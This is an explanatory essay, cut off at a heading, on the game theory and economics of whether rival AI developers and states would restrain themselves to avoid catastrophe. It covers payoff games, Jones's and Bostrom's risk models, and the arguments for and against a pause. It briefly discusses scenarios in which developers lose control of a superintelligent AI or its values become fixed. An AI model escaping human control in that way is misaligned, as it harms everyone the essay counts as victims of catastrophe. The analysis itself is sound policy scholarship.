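# Would self-interested firms and states coordinate on a safe transition to transformative technology?

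## The question and the economic ideas it rests on

A transformative technology is one that could reshape the economy and the balance of power between states. Building one may bring great gains to whoever leads, but it may also risk a catastrophe, meaning a disaster that wipes out the payoffs of every developer, including any that did nothing to cause it. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have asked whether self-interested firms and states would hold back enough to avoid the disaster, and which institutions would change their behavior. Most current work concerns advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but the underlying theory is older and comes from work on arms control, patent races and environmental treaties.

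Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms. Each earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. Pushing the frontier forward raises the chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The paper opens with an exchange from January 2026, in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Hassabis answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The two players could also be states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two superpowers that each choose to race or to pause, with three possible outcomes: a safe win, a safe loss to the rival, or ruin for everyone.

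In an invented example, coming first is worth 100 to a developer, coming second is worth 20, and a catastrophe leaves both with 0. If developers A and B both test their systems carefully, there is no risk of catastrophe and each has an even chance of coming first, so each can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. If A skips most of the testing while B still tests carefully, A's chance of coming first rises to 80%, but there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. A can then expect 0.9 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20) = 75.6, and B can expect 0.9 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20) = 32.4. If both skip most of the testing, each again has an even chance of coming first, but the chance of catastrophe is 20%, so each can expect 0.8 × 60 = 48. Both would prefer 60 to 48, but each can expect more by skipping most of the testing, whatever the other does.

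### What economists mean by self-interest

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines an economic agent as an entity with preferences. The agent can rank outcomes, and economists give each outcome a number, called a utility or payoff, that reflects its rank. Few choices lead to one certain outcome, so the agent multiplies the payoff of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. This sum is the expected payoff, and a rational agent picks the action with the highest one. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, writes this rule as choosing the action L that maximises E[U(L)], where U is utility and E is the probability-weighted average.

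Payoffs need not be money. Naudé recalls a puzzle about a coin tossed until it lands heads, with a prize that doubles at every toss. The average winnings are infinite, yet hardly anybody would pay much to play. Daniel Bernoulli's answer in 1738 was that people weigh what the money is worth to them rather than the amount itself. The 100 in the example above should likewise stand for everything that winning is worth to the developer.

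Self-interest adds the restriction that the agent gives no weight to harm done to others. Its choices still depend heavily on what it wants and fears for itself. A selfish chief executive, for example, may be afraid of dying. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster just reduces profits to zero. Roussel and colleagues set the value of a safe win at 1 and allow the loss from catastrophe to be larger, since extinction would be a greater loss than any strategic gain. As that loss grows, a selfish state has more reason to pause. Fear of defeat has the opposite effect. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes leaders who might accept a risk of extinction because they expect a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they hold back. The Cuban Missile Crisis continued even though President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even.

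Roussel and colleagues list survival, prosperity and position in the international system as states' main interests. Schelling (1960) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that "winning" means gaining by one's own values and does not depend on beating the adversary. Two states that want survival and prosperity can both gain in this sense. But if they care only about position, one state's rise is the other's fall, and their only shared interest is avoiding ruin.

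Treating a firm or a state as one actor is a simplification. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, observed that people expect a corporation to serve its stockholders and a state to serve its citizens, but that leaders can divert an organisation to their own ends and that a state "often has interests and ambitions apart from those of its citizens". A model with one player per firm or state leaves out the incentives of the people inside, such as a minister facing an election or an executive whose bonus depends on the next product. This matters little when everyone in the organisation wants roughly the same thing, but it is a serious flaw when the people who decide would get the benefits and others would bear most of the loss. One advantage of size is that firms and countries may have to deliberate in public before they act, which may make their intentions easier to read than a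 private person's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

### Externalities, dominant strategies and equilibria

When A skipped the tests, A gained 15.6 and B lost 27.6. B's loss is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and so does not enter the actor's own calculation. If Naudé's rule included this external cost, C, the agent would maximise E[U(L) − C(L)]. If A had to bear B's loss, skipping the tests would be worth 75.6 − 27.6 = 48 to A, less than the 60 from testing, so A would go on testing. This calculation still leaves out the losses of everyone else a catastrophe would hit.

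Choosing against a rival also differs from choosing against nature. The *Game Theory* entry gives the example of a traveller who must cross one of three bridges: a safe one, one under falling rocks and one full of cobras. A traveller facing only these dangers needs to know just the odds of surviving each bridge. If a gunman on the far bank is trying to guess which bridge the traveller will take, the odds depend on what each expects the other to expect. Game theory is the study of such choices. Its basic concept is the best response, the action that gives a player the highest expected payoff given what the other players do.

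Game theorists call a strategy dominant if it is the best response whatever the others do. The same entry gives an example from Plato, of a soldier waiting for an attack. If the line will hold, one more man will hardly matter, so by staying he risks death for nothing. If the line will break, staying is even more dangerous. He does better to run either way, and so do his comrades, so the army flees even though every man in it would have preferred that all stand and fight. Armies have dealt with this by executing deserters, which changes the payoffs but not the reasoning. Skipping the tests is also dominant in the invented case. If B is careful, A gets 75.6 by skipping them and 60 by doing them. If B is not, A gets 48 by skipping them and 32.4 by doing them.

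Where no strategy dominates, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues explain it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. The definition doesn't determine which shop they will end up in, and an equilibrium, though stable, may not be good for anyone.

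### Four games for two players

In the simplest games, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R (reward), and if both defect, each gets P (punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (sucker). How these four payoffs rank determines which game the players are in. The tables list the row player's payoff first, and the numbers are ranks from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), except in the stag hunt.

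In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. Besides the story of the two prisoners who gave the game its name, the Stanford Encyclopedia uses the example of a cap swap. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, while Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Each would be happiest with both caps and unhappiest with neither.

| | Rose gives her cap | Rose keeps her cap |
|---|---|---|
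| Bill gives his cap | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Bill keeps his cap | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Keeping the cap is the dominant strategy for both, so they do not swap, though both wanted to. Taking turns does not help. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer whose corn ripens second will not help his neighbour today, because he expects no help in return once his neighbour's harvest is in, and both lose their crops.

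The stag hunt needs only a small change, which puts R above T. The order is now R > T and P > S, where T and P may stand either way round or be equal. The textbook *Making Good Choices* has group work that succeeds only if everyone pitches in. With two students, and the payoffs that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives for hunters who can take a stag together or a hare alone, the game looks like this:

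| | Other student works on the project | Other student does something else |
|---|---|---|
| Works on the project | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Does something else | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

There are two equilibria, both working and both leaving, and both students prefer the first. They may not reach it if each doubts that the other will work. A student who thinks the partner will work with probability p expects 4p from working and 3 from leaving, so working is better only if p is above three quarters. At even odds the safe choice, leaving, is better, as it is in any stag hunt where T + P exceeds R + S. Taking turns doesn't help Hume's farmers, but it solves this game completely, because once one student has visibly done a share, the other's best response is to do the same. Much of the argument over restraint between rivals depends on this difference between the two games.

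In Chicken, the payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P. Two drivers approach each other on a single-lane road, and each wants the other to pull over.

| | Other driver pulls over | Other driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls over | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Keeps going | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The worst outcome is for both drivers to hold firm, so each driver's best response is the opposite of what the other does. In both stable outcomes, one driver yields. Each therefore has a motive to look reckless, and if both are convincing, they crash.

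In the harmony game, the order is R > T > S > P. *Making Good Choices* describes two neighbours who can't stand each other and are building a fence between their yards when, late in the day, a favourite sports programme comes on television.

| | Other neighbour stays | Other neighbour quits |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Quits | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each neighbour wants the fence enough to finish it alone if necessary, and neither trusts the other to put it in the right place. Staying in the project is therefore a dominant strategy for both, meaning it is each one's best choice whatever the other does. So they cooperate even without goodwill or anyone to enforce it.

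Defection can also dominate in games that are not dilemmas. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race game whose single rounds have T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Game theorists call this order deadlock, and both players do better when both are unsafe than when both are safe. Over the whole race, though, unsafe play accumulates a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster, so both would be better off safe once the risk exceeds about 13%. The invented case is just as sensitive to the assumed risks. It has the payoff order of a prisoner's dilemma, but becomes a stag hunt if one careless developer creates a 30% risk and two create a 40% risk. This sensitivity is a reason for caution about fixed labels such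 as those in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that classifies capability races as the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as the stag hunt.

### Four classic views of collective restraint

Olson's book is the standard source for pessimism about coordination. Olson argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act on their common interest, even if they agree unanimously about the goal and the method, unless someone coerces them or rewards each of them separately for contributing. Social scientists had commonly supposed that such groups would act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes this as a prisoner's dilemma with many players and gives air pollution as an example, since each person can enjoy the cleaner air that others' efforts produce. Three years after Olson, the biologist Garrett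 Hardin published "The Tragedy of the Commons", about a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so herders keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

Olson made an exception for small groups, which matters a good deal here because only a handful of firms and states can build the technology. Small groups may well act without coercion, but Olson thought that in most cases they stop short of what would be best for them all, and their largest members carry more than their share of the burden.

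Writing about nuclear strategy, Schelling argued that most international conflicts are bargaining situations in which some outcomes are worse for both sides than others, so even bitter rivals can gain from restraint. He noted that a successful labour strike does not ruin the employer and may never take place. John Strachey, a former British defence minister, told Schelling that until he read his book he had not understood that conflict and common interest could be parts of one structure. Schelling also acknowledged that the results of assuming rational actors might be a good approximation of behaviour or a caricature.

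The political scientist Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) drew on fisheries, irrigation systems and pastures that their users had managed for generations, often without a government in charge. In the systems that lasted, users had decided who belonged, watched one another's use and punished breaches lightly at first. Unlike the separated suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, herders can talk to each other and change the rules. Where people were strangers and could not communicate, Ostrom and her colleagues found roughly the overuse that Hardin's argument predicts. The successes she documented are weaker evidence about rival developers than about herders, because a village that overgrazes one summer can usually fix its rules by the next, while developers could not try again after a catastrophe that ended everyone's payoffs.

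The first step in judging a real case is to ask what a developer would choose if it had no rivals, because competition can't be to blame for a gamble that a monopolist would also take. The next steps are to work out what game the rivals are playing, how much a race would reduce safety, and whether restraint could hold without a government. The answers then need checking against how people, firms and AI systems behave. It makes sense to choose among remedies only after these steps. The remedies include changing developers' incentives, treaties, and lawful agreements between competitors. The calls for a slowdown that AI companies and their employees made in 2026 can also be weighed at that point.

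## Work out what one developer would choose if it had no rivals

Without developer B, developer A from the invented example would be certain to come first. It would get the full 100 if it tested carefully, but could expect only 90 if it skipped most of the testing and ran the 10% risk of catastrophe, so it would test. Each developer skips the tests only because it has a rival. This is a coordination failure, and an agreement that both could rely on would solve it.

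Suppose instead that testing takes so long that coming first is worth only 70 by the end of it. A would now skip the tests even with no competitor, because 90 is more than 70. A treaty requiring both A and B to test would leave each worse off by its own reckoning, since each can expect 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20 = 45 if both test and 48 if neither does. This is a preference failure, which better coordination among developers will not fix. The developer may be impatient or like taking risks, or most of the harm may fall on people whose losses it doesn't count.

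If Hassabis meant what he said about pausing, Google DeepMind has a coordination problem. Checking a claim like that requires knowing how much risk the decision-maker would accept if it had no rivals.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

Much of the later work on this starts from a model by the economist Charles Jones. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), he imagined an AI that makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The only decision is how long to run it. After T years, the chance that people are still alive is e^(−0.01T), and if they are, they consume e^(0.1T) times as much as today.

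Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g

where g is the growth rate, δ is the hazard rate (the yearly chance of catastrophe, given that none has happened yet) and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the average American, Jones put a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, the left side is 6% and the AI is worth switching on. But v rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and an extra year of life is worth more dollars. They should stop when v reaches 10.

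How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling. If the hazard is 1% a year and γ is 1, it is best to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it is best to run it for only 4.5 years, which raises consumption by 57% and carries a 4% risk of extinction. If the hazard is 2% a year, it is best never to switch the AI on, for either value of γ. Jones called the two hazard rates "completely made up", so the useful result is how much the answer changes with γ and the hazard rate.

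In a second version of the model, the AI carries a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt it. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. Growth without AI is 2% a year, and the last two columns add medical advances that cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%.

| | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth, longer lives | Unlimited consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
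| γ just above 1 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of at most 7.1%. Well-being today is 6 on a scale with a ceiling of 7, so infinite wealth can add only one point, and in present-value terms ordinary growth would deliver half of that anyway. Jones preferred values of γ above 1, as economists usually do, and at those values wealth alone justifies very little risk. He preferred them partly because a γ of 1 or less implies that infinite wealth justifies any risk short of certain annihilation.

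These are the choices of a planner adding up everyone's welfare, though a selfish person who discounts the future by 1% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of dying would arrive at the same figures. A firm might not. If a firm cares only about expected profit, a dollar is always worth a dollar to it, and v stays at 1. It would keep going as long as the hazard is below the growth rate of its profits. With profits growing at 10% a year, it would accept any yearly risk under 10%, while the average American would refuse to start at anything above about 1.7%. In between, a firm with no rivals at all would take a gamble that its own customers would turn down. (Where a monopolist would stop matters again when the question is whether rivals can restrain each other.)

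### Longer lives make selfish people bolder

An executive's fear of dying could easily make them accept more risk, because the technology might extend their life. In Jones's table, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2. To someone who discounts at 1% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of dying, a lasting benefit of 1 a year is worth 1/0.02 = 50. If the death rate halves, the same benefit is worth 1/0.015, or about 67. Giving up a quarter of 67 leaves 50, so the longer life justifies a risk of about 25% even with no gain in income. In this model, the benefit from extra years has no ceiling, unlike the benefit from extra consumption.

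The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this reasoning much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only the interests of people now alive, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. People have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence brought everyone's death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more. If x is the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

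The 97% threshold comes almost entirely from assuming 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%. The calculation also treats a 3% chance of 1,400 years as slightly better than a certain 40, and hardly anyone has preferences like that. Bostrom acknowledged that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die on the spot, and his later versions give additional years less weight. Despite these objections, a selfish person who expects the technology to cure ageing has a strong reason to hurry, whether or not anyone else is building it. This claim is weaker than the 97% threshold but matters more here.

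An online essay, *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, reached a similar view. Its author was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and concluded that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. On this view, spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, presumably because a safer system tempts these actors to launch sooner.

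### Whether a lone developer should wait

A developer without rivals that is willing to accept a gamble can still wait for better odds if safety research is making progress. Bostrom calculated how long waiting would be worthwhile for people now alive. In the table, each column is a level of risk from launching today, and each row is the share of the remaining risk that a year of safety work removes.

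| Yearly safety progress | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The logic is easiest to see in the middle row. At a 20% risk, a year of work lowers the risk by about 2 points, which raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%, a gain of one part in 40. A person with 40 years left has roughly a one in 40 chance of dying during that year. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so the best wait is short. Discounting the future by 3% a year makes the very long lifespans count for less and the waits longer. At a 50% risk with no safety progress, for example, the best choice changes from launching at once to never launching.

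Bostrom expected safety work to go fastest just after a system with human-level abilities exists, when researchers can study the system itself. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is therefore to develop quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Someone old, ill or poor has less to lose from an early launch than someone young and comfortable, so a single developer's timing would depend on who was in charge of it. The plan also requires a developer that can hold back a finished system, which is much easier to imagine without rivals. A pause is also best for some parameter values in Houlden's extension of Jones's model (2024), which allows for safety progress during a pause. That result came from a correction to the extension's code in August 2025.

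Waiting has another drawback if the world is already dangerous. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) distinguish state risk, which comes from being at a certain level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from moving to a new one. Nuclear arsenals are a state risk because every year with them brings some chance of disaster, even if nobody invents anything. Trying out a new and poorly understood kind of AI is a transition risk.

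State risk depends on how long the dangerous stage lasts. A hazard of 1% a year adds up to about an 18% chance of catastrophe if the stage lasts 20 years, and about 10% if it lasts ten. If progress stops at that stage for good, catastrophe is eventually certain. Reversing progress would not avoid the danger either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagined a shock that returned the world to 1924. The yearly hazard might well fall, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

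Transition risk works differently. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, slowing down only delays the danger. Slowing down helps when haste itself is dangerous. For example, if doubling the pace makes each year four times as risky, the transition takes half as long but its total risk doubles, and halving the pace would halve that risk. If doubling the pace less than doubles the yearly risk, slowing down increases the total. A complete halt always removes transition risk, but it leaves people exposed to whatever state risk they already face.

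Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argued that richer societies will pay more for safety, so the hazard first rises with technology and later falls. In their illustration, the hazard today is 0.1% a year and the chance of surviving in the long run is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. In the December 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

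This result concerns technology as a whole, so it is not a case against pausing AI. The two authors noted that holding back one dangerous technology while its safeguards advance may be safer than changing the speed of everything. They also assumed that a planner sets safety policy well. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) pointed out that the hoped-for decline in risk might never come, because an advanced AI's values could become fixed before anyone realised that growth was raising the danger. For a lone developer, then, the case for delay is strongest when the risk comes from the next step, safety work will use the time, and present dangers are small, though it is hard to be sure of the last condition.

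### How much safety would be worth paying for

A developer can also spend money to make the gamble safer. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they judge safety rules, based largely on the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. Jones (2025) applied this figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 the US economy produces per person in a year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a death risk of around 0.3%.

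People may be willing to pay more than it makes sense to spend, because the money may not reduce the risk. In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of what can be removed. Even so, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. It falls to 5.9% if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. Across Jones's ten million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, the best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was tiny or spending barely reduced it.

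The weakest part of this analysis is how effective safety spending would be, since nobody has measured it. Still, the figures show that selfish people could want far more safety than they are getting. Only the 29.5% figure includes any value for future generations.

Shulman and Thornley reached a similar conclusion in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to road safety. They considered a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion. They assumed it would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the low end of the official range, and after heavy discounting, the benefit is worth $646 billion, of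 which $517 billion goes to Americans alive today.

The 0.1 points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defended it by saying that the package would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least one out of 1,000 worlds like this one. AI also accounts for only about $10 billion of the cost, and most of the rest goes on biological threats, so the calculation doesn't show how fast AI should advance. But it suggests a preference failure inside a single country. The United States doesn't need China's permission to buy better vaccines or monitor its own wastewater, and by this estimate it spends too little on such things even when only its own citizens' self-interest is counted.

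Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not justify paying researchers to abandon every slightly dangerous technology, or cutting pensions to fund underground colonies from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley thought that voters would reject such measures, and that a policy based on what people alive today are willing to pay would remove almost as much of the risk.

### Harms that a developer does not bear

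Most of the people who would be willing to pay for this much safety don't decide how much to buy. A firm can lose no more than its own assets. If a firm worth $1 trillion creates a 1% risk of killing everyone, its expected loss is $10 billion. At Jones's figure of $100,000 per person, the same risk costs 330 million Americans $33 trillion. A firm that considered only its own losses would turn down a $20 billion safety measure that removed the whole risk. Jones wrote that the AI companies' actions clearly have "huge externalities" and asked whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Taxes and liability belong with the later step of changing what developers gain and lose.

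A government counts more of the harm than a firm does, but it tends to count only the harm to its own citizens. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a president who cares only about American lives ignores about 96% of the deaths in a global catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley consider a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it costs more than it is worth to the United States alone, but it would be well worth the money for a group of countries that shared the cost. The two kinds of failure overlap here, because a government that ignores harm to foreigners can still gain by sharing costs with other countries.

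Firms and governments have little selfish reason to count future generations, who cannot pay or vote. Counting them usually strengthens the case for caution. In Jones's 2023 model, the less one discounts the future, the less risk is worth taking even for infinite wealth, and in the limit the acceptable risk falls to zero. This result, too, reverses if AI halves the death rate. Giving the future nearly full weight then pushes the acceptable risk above 90%, because all later generations would live longer as well. Jones also noted that his method treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as no better or worse than a 10% chance of extinction. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and a developer who agreed would accept less risk than his figures suggest.

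A government could take all these losses into account and still press ahead because it fears defeat. Carl Shulman pointed out in 2019 in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft of Aschenbrenner's work, that getting richer does not remove this fear. Rivals may therefore never act on the greater willingness to pay for safety that comes with wealth.

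## Identify the game that rival developers are playing

A developer that would stop if it were alone may still race because it expects a rival to race. An agreement to pause can help only if the parties would want to keep it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would break the agreement even if it were certain that the other would comply, whereas in a stag hunt, each would comply if it were confident enough that the other would too. Both descriptions of AI development have serious defenders.

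### The case that nobody can afford to pause

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote Trammell's paper on growth and risk, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, will give a decisive economic and military advantage. In the same series of essays, he called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because governments that understood the technology well enough to fear it would also realise that if they fell a few months behind, they might never catch up. Each would be tempted to break out of a treaty and would expect the others to do the same.

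Policy groups in Washington make a similar argument. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute replied that an American pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to a $53 billion investment plan by the Chinese company Alibaba. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, made the same objection to a bill in Congress that would ban advanced AI in the United States. Both objections are about one country pausing alone. Pausing alone would leave a country worse off in a stag hunt too, so the objections don't show whether a country would gain by breaking a joint pause.

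The commentator Hunter Ash did address that question, in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and it can retaliate if attacked. Ash argued that building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, and that a country that had held back would have nothing to retaliate with. On this view, a joint pause works only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

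Rival developers may not become more willing to cooperate over time, either. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most mental work, compares the problem with overfishing. Fishing nations gradually gain a reason to cooperate because overfishing eventually makes fishing unprofitable for all of them, and they can all see the stocks shrinking. But using a lead in AI does not deplete it, a rival's safety failures are mostly invisible, and the first developer to succeed may end the contest.

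### The case that restraint could hold

In a 2023 Time article, Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, objected to comparing AI development to an arms race. Someone can win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, she argued, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case rushing is a mistake even for a selfish developer. She compared developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person starts to run because someone clumsier might run first.

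Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) argues that although companies say they are racing and are clearly moving fast, they may have no good reason to race. If several cities are hauling wooden horses through their gates, each hoping for treasure, that is no reason to haul in the biggest one. We can't tell which game developers are in by watching them race, because racing is an equilibrium of both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma.

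In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue against racing from the assumptions used to justify it, namely that superintelligence could overwhelm a nuclear power and that governments know it. A system that strong would also threaten the state that built it if control failed, and a rival facing permanent defeat would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Even without a war, the few people in control of the system could overthrow their own government.

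Katzke and Futerman concluded that the rivals face a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race to build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

Much of this follows from their assumption that states care above all about survival. A state that wants only to be safe gains almost nothing from supremacy if nobody else is seeking it, so even a small risk is a reason to hold back. But a state that values supremacy for its own sake would get a payoff above 2 from building alone, and the question is whether that payoff exceeds the one from joint restraint.

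### Where one game turns into the other

The LessWrong essay answers this with a short calculation. Let W be the payoff from winning safely, D the payoff from catastrophe, and q the chance that whoever builds the system loses control of it. If both sides pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. A side that builds while the other pauses can expect

(1 − q)W + qD

D is negative, so this falls below 0 once

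q > W / (W + |D|)

where |D| is the size of the loss. Above that line, neither side gains by breaking a joint pause, so the pause is a Nash equilibrium. If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the line is at 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the line is at 1%. Ash's 50% is right only for someone who thinks catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

For example, suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10 and catastrophe −90, and each side has an even chance of winning if both build.

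| | Risk of 5% | Risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Building alone | 5 | −10 |
| Both pausing | 0 | 0 |
| Both building | −4.5 | −18 |
| Pausing alone | −14 | −26 |

With a 5% risk, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Building alone is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, compared with 0 for a joint pause, and if the other side builds, building is still better than pausing (−4.5 against −14). With a 20% risk, they are in a stag hunt. Building alone is then worth −10, so a side that trusts its rival to pause will pause too, but a side that expects its rival to build will also build, because −18 is better than −26.

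The payoff from losing does not appear in the formula. A worse loss cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because a side that is sure its rival has paused has no reason to fear losing. But it does raise how confident a side must be that its rival will pause before pausing is the better choice. In the 20% column, a side must put that chance above 44%. If the loss were 50 instead of 10, the threshold would be 71%.

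The trust required also depends on the danger. With the original payoffs, a side needs to be 81% sure that its rival will cooperate when the risk is 12%, but only 11% sure when the risk is 50%. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification, the means of checking that others are keeping an agreement, need not be perfect. But developers could easily go on racing when the risk is only just high enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

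In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, distrust alone has this effect. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. So the United States builds it, even though it doesn't want to dominate anyone. It would hold back if inspections could reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

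The table assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If the risk were 20% with one builder and 30% with two, joining a race would be worth −27 and staying out −26. Pausing would then be best whatever the rival did, so the developers would be playing the harmony game. Grace's thin ice example may be like this, since a second runner makes the ice more likely to break.

### Breaking a pause and breaking a speed limit

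A developer that breaks a total pause might take the whole prize. If the agreement only limits the pace, both sides keep developing and a cheat merely improves its odds. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out this case for the research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A, the other gets B, and x is the chance that a country comes first if it keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost c. Despite the report's title, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if

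(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is a country's expected gain from accelerating alone. If c exceeds this gain, careful development and a race are both equilibria, and both countries prefer careful development.

In the invented case of developers A and B, x is 20%, so the left side is 0.3 × (100 − 20) = 24. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a careless developer's expected loss is 8.4. This is less than 24, so the developer gains by skipping the tests. If the risk is 30%, the expected loss is 25.2, which is more than 24, so the case becomes a stag hunt.

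The result also depends on how soon AGI might arrive. In a second version of the model, the two countries choose a pace and earn something in every round until AGI appears. In the 10% risk case, restraint requires careful development to earn about 1.7 more per round than accelerating alone if there is a 10% chance of AGI in each round, and 15.6 more if the chance is 50%. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when AGI is likely to arrive sooner. The model allows careful development to be more profitable before AGI arrives, but a developer that speeds up will often have a better product to sell, in which case interim profits also discourage restraint.

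### When one side is ahead

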